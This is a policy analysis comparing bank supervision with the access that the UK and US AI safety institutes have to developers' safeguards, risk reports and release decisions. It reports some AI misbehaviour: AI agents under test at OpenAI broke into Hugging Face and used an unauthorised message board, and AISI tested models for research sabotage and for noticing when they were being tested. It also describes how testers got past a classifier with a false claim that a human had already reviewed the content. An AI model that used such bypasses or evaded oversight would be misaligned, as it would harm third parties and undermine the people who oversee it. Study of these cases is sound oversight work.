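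The case also shows the value of keeping records of supervision. The Federal Reserve released more than two dozen normally confidential documents with its review, including examination results and letters to the bank. Outsiders could see what the supervisors had known and when, and judge the supervisors as well as the bank.

Barr also wrote in his review that a shift in the stance of supervisory policy had "impeded effective supervision", partly by reducing standards. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, quotes this passage and calls such conclusions the most interesting in the review, but also "the most nebulous". It is hard to prove that a general change in attitude made a particular examiner hesitate.

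### The narrowing of 2025 and 2026

Two American supervisors, the OCC and the FDIC, have since drawn a different lesson from the same failure. They now argue that it showed the need to focus on material financial risks, and that examiners had been spending too much time on paperwork.

The Federal Reserve acted first, telling examiners in an October 2025 memo not to devote "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation", Fortune (2025) reported. Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, said in the Federal Reserve's announcement (2025) that the aim was to sharpen the focus of supervision, not to narrow it. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced the memo the following April. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles*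 (2026) that the new principles on balance favour the banks, in both procedure and substance.

OCC head Jonathan Gould told bank chief executives in February 2026 that the agency was reviewing all outstanding warnings (MRAs) that had not yet led to enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026).

The largest change came in a joint rule by the OCC and the FDIC, published in the Federal Register (2026) in September and effective from 2 November. It defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the usual basis for a cease-and-desist order. Some courts had followed a description that a regulator gave Congress in 1966, which covered any imprudent practice whose *possible* consequences included abnormal risk or loss. Under the new definition, an imprudent practice counts only if it has already materially harmed the bank's finances,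 or is *likely* to harm them materially or present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund.

The rule also wrote the tests for an MRA into regulation. The agencies can still tell a bank to correct a lesser violation of banking law, but they can raise any other weakness that doesn't meet the tests only as a supervisory observation, which the bank may ignore. Examiners can't ask for a plan in response to an observation, track what the bank does about it, or turn it into a finding merely because the bank has ignored it. Under the OCC's new manual, examiners also have to close a finding as soon as they confirm that the fix works, without waiting to see whether it lasts.

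Critics told the agencies that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience as supervisors. They also said examiners could have caught the risks at Silicon Valley Bank under the new test, because throughout 2022 they could have considered a large rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable.

That answer is fair for the bond losses but less convincing for the three findings of May 2022 on the board, risk management and internal audit. To issue those under the new test, an examiner would have to explain, well before any harm was visible, how a weak audit department could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. For large banks, the OCC can still use a "notice of deficiency" to deal with serious failures of risk management that don't meet the test for an MRA. But the OCC classes the notice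 as an informal enforcement action, and examiners must consult the agency's enforcement lawyers before recommending one, so they can't use it as readily as an ordinary finding.

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). In *Matters Requiring Attention for Violations of Laws and Regulations* (2026), the OCC also proposed writing into regulation a distinction between "substantive" and "technical" violations of the law. The OCC published its manual on findings for the first time in August (OCC, 2026), and the system has become more open in that respect.

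These changes leave in place the power to examine all of a bank's affairs and the 12-month cycle. An examiner can still read the risk committee's minutes and question the person who wrote its papers. But examiners may ask for fewer such records if they can do less with them. If the minutes show that nobody challenged a doubtful forecast, but the examiner cannot connect this to material harm or a violation of the law, the bank is now free to leave its committee as it is.

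## Which documents and risk assessments the institutes see

AISI and CAISI can ask an AI developer for the kinds of documents a bank examiner could demand, but the developer may refuse. The public usually learns what the institutes received only if the developer announces it.

The institutes would benefit from seeing papers on how a model's safeguards work, the results of the developer's own tests, the developer's internal risk assessment, and the drafts of that assessment and objections staff raised to it.

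| Document | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on how safeguards work | Received from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 | Received from Anthropic in 2025; not publicly known for OpenAI |
| The developer's own test results | Some on safeguards, probably, from Anthropic; otherwise not publicly known | Some on safeguards, probably, from Anthropic; otherwise not publicly known |
| The full internal risk assessment | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
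| Unpublished drafts and dissenting analyses | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

An institute could have received a document even if there is no public record of it. Developers share such papers in confidence, and British ministers avoid discussing what AISI has.

### Papers on how safeguards work

In September 2025 Anthropic reported giving testers at two government institutes details of its safeguards' architecture and content policy, a record of known vulnerabilities, and its safeguards reports. The policy details included specific requests that Anthropic prohibits and its criteria for judging answers. Anthropic may have given one institute more than the other.

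These documents save testers a lot of time. Testers who know exactly what the policy prohibits can tell a dangerous answer that should have been blocked from one that Anthropic meant to allow. A list of known vulnerabilities keeps a team from spending half of a one-week test rediscovering them. For example, the government testers found that they could get past an early classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content.

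AISI also received OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse and details of its safeguards' design, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI did not say whether it had given CAISI any documents about ChatGPT Agent.

Charnock and colleagues propose a scale of minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels for such disclosures. For safeguards, a developer at the minimal level lists the measures it uses, the types of incident it tracks and the vulnerabilities it knows about. At the substantial level, it also explains the architecture of its filters and gives performance figures for them. Comprehensive disclosure adds direct access to the classifiers and the data used to train refusals. Both companies went beyond the minimal level in 2025.

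Developers did not necessarily document the rest of their products as well. To test whether models would sabotage research, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*) built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These AISI testers worked out how the real tool operates by intercepting the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers, though Anthropic might have supplied the information on request. Charnock and colleagues class the architecture of such software as comprehensive information.

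The evidence from 2025 is also getting old. Anthropic has since promised, in its June 2026 announcement about Claude Fable 5, to notify American officials of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response, and let them see its threat intelligence reports before publication. It made no matching promise to Britain in that announcement. Three months later, it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that this also excluded the institute from the period when safeguards can still change before launch. It is not publicly known whether AISI received any documents about Mythos 5.1.

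### The developers' own test results

The AI Security Institute (AISI) listed the results of internal evaluations among the information that companies should discuss with outside testers, so that testers can calibrate their own findings.

At the minimal level on Charnock and colleagues' scale, a developer only answers yes or no to a question about its results. OpenAI gave METR an assurance of this kind, saying that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Such an assurance is useful because it should reveal a large discrepancy between the two sets of tests, but METR could not tell from it how good OpenAI's tests were.

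At the substantial level, the developer explains its methods and gives sample sizes and confidence intervals. At the comprehensive level, it provides full evaluation reports and transcripts of attempts to attack the model. The transcripts can show whether a model failed a task because it lacked ability or because the testers set the task up badly. Full reports can also show whether a reassuring score came from a model with its safeguards on.

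The institutes have probably seen some results about safeguards. Anthropic shared its safeguards reports with them, and the one it published in May 2025 included pre-release evidence of how well its classifiers worked, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It is not publicly known whether either institute has received a developer's full results on dangerous capabilities. Neither company listed such results, or information about training data, in its September 2025 account of what it had shared.

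Public system cards contain many of these results. But a developer normally publishes the card when it releases the model, which is too late for an institute to use it to calibrate pre-release tests.

The full versions call for care because a transcript of a biology test may contain information about a specific pathogen, and one from a safeguards test may explain how to defeat a filter. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details that the evaluator doesn't need, and giving the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security. A government institute is better placed than most evaluators to meet that requirement. AISI says it limits each group of staff to the information their role requires, and uses code names for the companies and for each pre-release test.

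### Why a safeguards report is not a risk assessment

A safeguards report on Anthropic's protections against biological weapons, for example, would explain how the classifiers work, what they block, and how well they stand up to attack. Anthropic covers similar ground in its February 2026 risk report, but also judges its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible".

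No test of a classifier could establish that by itself. Anthropic also assumes that making a biological weapon takes months, and that a non-expert would need answers to dozens of questions over several weeks. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work on many questions without making the answers worse. If this assumption is right, an attack that gets one answer past the classifier matters much less. Anthropic admits that someone might instead get a usable plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, in which case it would have less confidence in its safeguards.

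The company also has to consider people whose requests never reach the filter. In February it was allowing one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. A much larger gap came to light in August, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, and even a perfect classifier would not have affected those chats because the filters were off.

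Finally, Anthropic weighs the remaining risk against the benefits of continuing. In February it concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business as a leading developer let it do several useful things. A government biologist could accept every figure about the classifiers and still reject that conclusion. With only the safeguards report, the biologist could check whether the classifiers worked as claimed, but not whether Anthropic was right to accept the remaining risk.

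Since February, Anthropic has generally included the contents of its old safeguards reports in its risk reports. If it still sends the institutes unpublished material on safeguards, they may now also receive its judgment of the risk, or they may receive only the chapters about filters. Neither arrangement has been publicly confirmed.

### Who sees the full assessment

Anthropic publishes its risk reports, so AISI and CAISI can read the public versions like anyone else. That is more than many companies offer, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. An institute would learn more if it also saw the unredacted reports before release and were invited to say whether it agreed with them.

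Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, sets out who receives the company's risk reports. Staff draft a report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. At least 200 employees receive the final text without redactions. When Anthropic arranges a full outside review, the reviewers receive a version with only legally required redactions.

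The policy does not name a government institute as a recipient. On its Transparency Hub, a page about its safety practices that it updated the same month, Anthropic lists AISI and CAISI among the testers of its models but names only the board and the trust as recipients of its risk reports. It refers to reviewers there as "independent external parties".

That wording could include an institute, as could the "trusted external parties" from whom Anthropic usually seeks comments on a draft. The best public sign that the institutes have seen some of the reasoning is that Anthropic, in its 2025 account of their work, credited them with testing its assumptions and identifying where its threat models (descriptions of how harm might come about) needed more evidence. However, helping to improve Anthropic's methods doesn't mean that they received its finished assessment and judged the conclusion.

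In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) said it had shown METR all the text it had removed from the public version. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but identified some places where further analysis would help.

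METR was harsher about another part of Anthropic's case, the argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR then wrote an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines that the update anticipated (METR, 2026). METR is an outside organization with no legal powers, but its public criticism apparently got the report changed.

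AISI tested Opus 4.6 for sabotage of safety research before the model's release on 5 February. The sabotage assessment that METR reviewed is dated 11 February, so AISI's testers cannot have used that version. They may have seen a draft, but neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have said so.

Anthropic has named METR each time, and it would have had much the same reason to name a government institute, whose agreement with a report would carry weight with the public. It has not named AISI or CAISI, which suggests that neither routinely reviews these reports. This is only moderate evidence, since a government might ask a company not to disclose such a review.

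There is less public evidence about OpenAI. Its 2025 framework provides for an internal report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, but OpenAI mentioned neither when it listed what it had given AISI. Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain provides for an exchange of technical information, which may or may not include a risk assessment.

Charnock and colleagues' scale also has no entry for this document, in which the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. At the comprehensive level, a developer shares its full evaluation reports, including methods, thresholds and results. A developer could therefore get the top score without sharing its judgment about the remaining risk.

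A government institute seems to meet most of the conditions for taking METR's role under Anthropic's policy, including experience testing for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic. The company wants to avoid reviewers whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. AISI gets its budget from the British government, but it needs the companies' goodwill to test models before release. Anthropic also asks reviewers to publish their findings, but CAISI has stopped publishing its reports.

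Even an institute that qualified might wait a long time to be invited, because Anthropic has to arrange a full outside review in only two cases. One is when a report covers a model that passes Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions hide something important. The other is when the trust asks for a review. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not ask for a review of the August 2026 report, and thinks it should ask for one next time.

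The review would also come after the chief executive has approved the report. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to move the review earlier, and may eventually require reviewers to finish before the board sees the report.

More than 200 employees can read the full text, so secrecy alone is a weak reason to keep it from an institute. A better reason for a developer to hesitate is that governments can restrict a model, while METR can only publish a critical review. In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic's own tests later suggested that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities.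 After that experience, a company might well hesitate to give officials a frank account of everything that worries it. Banks may have a similar fear, but they are required to disclose their problems to officials.

### Drafts and dissenting analyses

A finished assessment may reveal little about how close the judgment was. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people the company worries about. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said in August that its models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new threshold.

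The company may have had a sound reason for the change, since "significantly help" is vague and could apply to a good textbook. But the models might have met the old threshold. Earlier drafts and staff objections could show whether anyone at the company thought they had, and whether the company changed the threshold because of better evidence about weapons or because the old one had become inconvenient.

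Under Anthropic's policy, staff check a draft risk report for weak methods and gaps, and their comments go with it to the chief executive and later to the board and the trust. The rules for outside review provide for sharing the report but not those comments, so a reviewer could read the full final report without knowing what objections staff had raised. Anthropic may share more in practice, since it gave METR other materials as well.

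One internal critique is public. Anthropic published a review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team with the 2025 pilot report, so both institutes could read it. But people tend to be more guarded when writing for publication than when writing for colleagues, and a bank examiner can ask for documents written only for colleagues. Neither institute is publicly known to have received such a document from any developer.

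### What the institutes write, and who reads it

AISI writes much of its report before it has the model. Its staff settle the methods, the form of the results and the likely headline claims in advance, and its research directors and outside advisers can comment on the draft. This leaves more time for testing when the testing window is short. For quick automated tests, the institute has aimed to finish everything, including the report, within one to two weeks.

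The institutes normally share their findings with the developer first, as the two institutes did with Anthropic when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Those findings covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, according to NIST. AISI's reports to OpenAI in 2025 were narrower, and each described a particular vulnerability for the company's engineers to fix.

AISI withholds some information from developers too. It wants to tell them enough to trust its results and fix problems without revealing its full testing methods. It has also had to work out how to tell a developer about a finding that touches on national security when the details might be secret.

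Each institute can also inform its own government. It is not publicly known which of CAISI's findings go to other agencies or the White House, or whether officials receive the same text as the developer.

The public gets the least, and what it gets varies. The report by Souly and colleagues shows how much AISI can publish. It says that an automated grader flagged possible sabotage by the four models tested, but people reviewed a sample of the flagged cases and found only false alarms. It also says that, without extended reasoning, the pre-release version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. These details help readers judge how far to trust AISI's finding of no sabotage.

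UK AISI also publishes broader work, such as its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines two years of test results to show how AI capabilities are changing. The report is more useful to a minister planning a budget than to someone judging whether a particular release was wise.

Some findings reach the public only through the company whose model was tested. In June 2026 Anthropic said that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This may be a fair summary, but Anthropic was about to bring back a model that the government had restricted and had a strong reason to choose favourable words. An account published by CAISI would have been more convincing. Anthropic also did not say how many attacks CAISI tried or whether the researchers had any reservations.

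No published agreement requires a developer to respond to an institute's findings in the way a bank must respond to a formal finding from its supervisor. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicised some of their fixes, but outsiders can't tell how many findings the companies rejected or postponed. AISI could check OpenAI's fixes in 2025 only because the company kept giving it access.

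## What the institutes learn of decisions inside the company

A developer's papers on its classifiers can explain how the safeguards work, but not why the company decided they were good enough. To find that out, an outsider has to read what the decision-makers wrote at the time or talk to the people who advised them. AISI and CAISI have had a lot of contact with developers' engineers, but there is no public evidence that either institute has seen the records of a release decision or has a right to question a developer's risk staff in private.

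### Meetings with engineers

AISI and OpenAI met about once a week during AISI's 2025 attacks on the company's biological safeguards. OpenAI describes frequent ad hoc meetings, including work with its technical teams on specific faults. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with its government testers during critical phases and held frequent technical discussions with them.

An engineer can explain in ten minutes something a tester would need days to work out. Frequent contact also lets an institute learn things that aren't written down, such as an engineer's worry about an earlier launch date. Some of the discussion went beyond the safeguards themselves to how Anthropic monitors models in use and how quickly it can respond to problems, and Anthropic says it valued the institutes' views on both.

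But the company could decide who came to these meetings and what they talked about. A bank examiner, by contrast, can choose whom to question and ask about a particular decision. Neither company has said that the institutes met anyone whose job was to challenge a launch, or that they spoke to any employee alone. Members of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team could easily have joined a technical discussion, because they are researchers. Even so, an employee who criticised a launch in front of colleagues would know the company could trace the remark.

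The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings feed into "day‑to‑day engagement with AI companies". This describes what AISI tells the companies without specifying what it can ask them.

### Board papers, audit reports and release decisions

No public source shows that AISI or CAISI has received board or committee papers, an internal audit report, or the record of a release decision from any developer.

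Such evidence is most likely to appear in the companies' accounts. OpenAI listed five kinds of special access that it gave AISI in 2025, and the only document among them was its policy guidance on biological misuse. Anthropic's list was longer, but every item concerned safeguards. AISI has published about a hundred blog posts since February 2024, on subjects such as tests, safeguards, incidents and partnerships. None of the titles mentions a board, an internal audit or a decision to release a model.

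This is only moderate evidence that the institutes haven't seen such records. OpenAI called its work with them some of the deepest public-private collaboration of its kind, so it had a reason to list anything impressive. But a company might not want to reveal that it had shared board minutes, since anyone suing it could then ask for them too, and AISI would be unlikely to blog about a confidential paper. Officials may also have heard about decisions in conversation without seeing a document.

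The institutes may never have asked about decisions inside the company. Specialists mostly think of access in technical terms. The matrix by Hurel and colleagues covers six types of access, from ordinary queries to model internals, training data, evaluation data and computing infrastructure. An evaluator could have all six and still not know who approved the launch. Hurel and colleagues include "development documentation" in their definition of white-box access, the deepest level, but that phrase more naturally means records of how engineers built the model than committee minutes.

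The White House's framework for early access to models could go further than any of this. Because it is unpublished, outsiders can't rule out that it includes questions about how companies make decisions, or that it lets someone other than CAISI ask them.

### When risk staff advise delay and lose

A hypothetical case shows why these records matter. A developer plans to launch a model in two weeks, and AISI has access to it for one week. The developer's risk staff find that the classifier lets through about one in 50 harmful requests in very long conversations. They advise a month's delay so that engineers can retrain the classifier. The chief executive overrules them, arguing that account monitoring will catch anyone who exploits the weakness.

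The model test may miss the problem altogether. If AISI's testers try 30 harmful requests in long conversations, and each has a 2% chance of getting through, there is about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that they see no failure. If they do see one, they will report it as a discovery. The test cannot show them that the company already knew about the problem, or that some of its staff thought it was a reason to wait.

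A safeguards report might not help much either. If long conversations make up 1% of the company's own tests, the flaw raises the overall failure rate by only 0.02 percentage points. A good report would also list known vulnerabilities, as the documents Anthropic shared in 2025 did, so AISI would learn that the company knew about the flaw. But the list wouldn't show that anyone had advised delay, and AISI might reasonably assume that everyone considered the flaw minor.

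The decision memo would record the objection, who overruled it and why. The reason is especially useful because AISI can test it. Its testers could spend their remaining days running the attack from an account with the normal monitoring switched on, to find out whether the chief executive is right that the monitoring catches it. But the side that won the argument usually writes the memo, and could reduce weeks of dispute to a sentence saying that staff had raised concerns about long conversations and that monitoring addressed them.

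In a private interview, the head of risk could explain how firm the advice was, whether the chief executive looked at the figures, and whether the company set the launch date before it had any results. They might add that the monitoring team takes a week to review a suspicious account, a detail nobody thought to include in the memo. But they might also be wrong, or resentful at being overruled, so AISI would need the memo to check their account. It might also need the memo to know whom to interview.

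Even with both, AISI could conclude little from one overruled objection, because cautious risk staff will sometimes recommend a delay that isn't worthwhile, and it is part of an executive's job to say so. If AISI could read the memos for ten launches and found that executives had overruled the risk staff every time, it would have much better grounds for concern.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored concerns staff raised about the security of its models months before the break-in. Executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The newspaper relied on company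 emails, which may not include all of the executives' reasons.

The dispute was about how to test models safely, not whether to release one, but an evaluator would have had the same difficulty learning of it. AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5's hacking abilities that spring. Such a test could have shown that the model was dangerous to experiment on, but not that people inside the company were already saying so.

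### METR's six days at OpenAI

The nonprofit METR has come closer to a developer's internal affairs than any other outside group, at least in public. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR investigate how OpenAI's agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, gives an unusually frank account of the terms.

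Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did the work. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August when they raised questions about the data.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other on an unauthorised message board. The investigators also asked to speak to researchers working on the incident, and talked to nine in some depth. To help them analyse the material, OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models and turned off the cyber classifiers that had been blocking the analysis.

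For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. They then discovered that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was the name of an agent. They had thought it was a stage of a project.

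METR also checked whether the larger set was complete. It took 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This kind of check is a good way to avoid relying on the company's word.

METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. It also couldn't run the model mainly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible to its own researchers too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running all the models involved, searching their training data, reading full transcripts and interviewing staff. At OpenAI, METR got most of the transcripts and some of the interviews.

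The agreement also limited METR to seven questions, all about the agents' behaviour and the circumstances of the test. Its scope did not cover the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation or its plans for repair. The nine interviews covered what the agents had done and how OpenAI had compiled the data. An investigator could have followed these terms fully without hearing about the warnings that The New York Times reported a month later.

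OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of its choices in drafting and negotiating the text.

In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, some readers thought the terms were much too restrictive. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when the company could edit it and withhold future access. This reader wanted AI incidents investigated the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates American plane crashes. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice supplied more data when the first batch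 proved inadequate.

The first reader's criticism is right about the dependence on goodwill, since METR got a second and third visit because OpenAI chose to offer them. But it goes too far, because METR published findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI and described the limits on its work in detail.

METR had earlier tried an easier way to learn what tests alone can't show. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An institute could add a question about whether anyone responsible for risk had advised against the release. The company's answer would be in writing, though it could be false or evasive.

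Other outsiders may have seen more of how OpenAI operates. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings and help improve its policies and procedures. That work covers some of what METR could not examine, but CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI rather than reporting to the public.

### The White House accord

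The six companies that signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 have promised to create something much closer to a bank's risk staff and governance records. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has agreements with both institutes, did not sign.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the two-page text calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it reveals. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. All of them should report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the fixes happen.

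Banks divide the work in a similar way. The people who run a business control its risks, a separate group checks their work, auditors check both groups, and the board hears from all three. In the invented case above, the head of risk could appeal to a committee of directors, and the appeal would leave a written record. This would be a real improvement, though a company might argue that its controls had worked as intended and that the dispute was only about how much risk to accept.

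The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

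The companies made a weaker promise about their boards. Each will "aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). This wording doesn't commit a company to holding the meeting by that date.

The December deadlines are also easier to meet than they may sound. A company can hire an auditor on 31 December and give it nothing to read until spring, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Some companies may only need to adapt what they have. Anthropic already has a team that challenges its safety methods, and OpenAI's board has a safety committee. It would be more informative to know whether the new teams can see unreleased models, and whether anyone outside the launch team decides their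 pay and promotion.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump seemed to doubt that outsiders could do the job. He told reporters it was very hard to have somebody "get into these models" because they are so complex. METR's work at OpenAI suggests that three outsiders can learn a great deal in six days if the company cooperates, although the three relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and worried about the agents' errors.

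### Where the reports would go

Under the published terms, the auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's board. Nothing in the public accounts of the accord entitles AISI or CAISI to receive a copy of an audit, attend a committee meeting or question the auditor. No audit has come due yet, so a company could still decide to share one.

Other offices also work on the administration's follow-up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead the working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the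 government should handle the technology.

The task force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. A bank supervisor might give the same warning, but the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The planned reporting system also concerns incidents, so it would record a jailbreak after someone had used it, but not the advice that a chief executive had rejected a month earlier.

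CAISI might still hear about some of this informally through its ties to the White House. Any CAISI officials who move there could read material that companies send to the task force, but that would help CAISI's testers only if the officials could pass on what they read.

AISI is less directly involved, because the accord is between the companies and the American government. It could ask Anthropic, Google or OpenAI for an auditor's report, and they could agree or refuse, as with any other request. Google DeepMind's memorandum provides for the exchange of technical information, which might include an auditor's findings about technical controls. AISI also has a chance to influence the standards. In October it described the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry to develop them. The companies could adopt some of those practices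 by the January deadline without letting AISI check whether they follow them.

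## What happens when a developer says no, and what the law compels

Access is voluntary in law because AISI cannot go to court if an AI developer ignores its request, whereas a court can punish a British bank that ignores its supervisor's demand for documents. CAISI is in much the same position. Refusing can still harm a developer if the government has other ways to hurt it. A developer may also not be entirely free to agree. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to keep new models from British testers for a time, so AISI's access depended on the US government as well as on the companies.

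### Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.1 from AISI

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Only approved members of Project Glasswing, an industry group that Anthropic formed around the original Mythos, could use Mythos 5.1. By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic did not give AISI the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before release. The Next Web had not independently verified the FT's report, but Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, later publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

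Anthropic's reason is less clear, because the company did not publicly explain the decision. Its launch announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), comes closest to an explanation. In it, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to other partners, including international ones. This suggests that Anthropic was waiting for permission, but it is also consistent with Anthropic having chosen a cautious launch and keeping officials informed.

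Even if nobody had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, it had a reason to be cautious about sending a newer version of Mythos to a foreign government agency. In June the US government had imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users, and it did not lift the controls on Fable 5 until July.

British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, according to the Financial Times. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. The government's public comments were milder. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release the previous week.

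The Astra test shows that American developers had not stopped sharing models with AISI altogether, but it is little evidence of what Anthropic was doing. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lacked Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had not singled Britain out. ENISA had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the institute with more capacity did not take part in the testing. The American testers may well have been thorough, but CAISI no longer publishes its reports.

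### The White House asks to go first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico and Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) both reported that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official defended the request, telling Politico that "they're American companies" and that it had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

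A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, but the companies did not. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Officials of two governments with different interests gave consistent accounts, which is fairly strong evidence that the request was real. Nobody has published a text of the request, so it isn't clear which models it covered, how long the American tests could take, or what the White House would have done if a company had refused.

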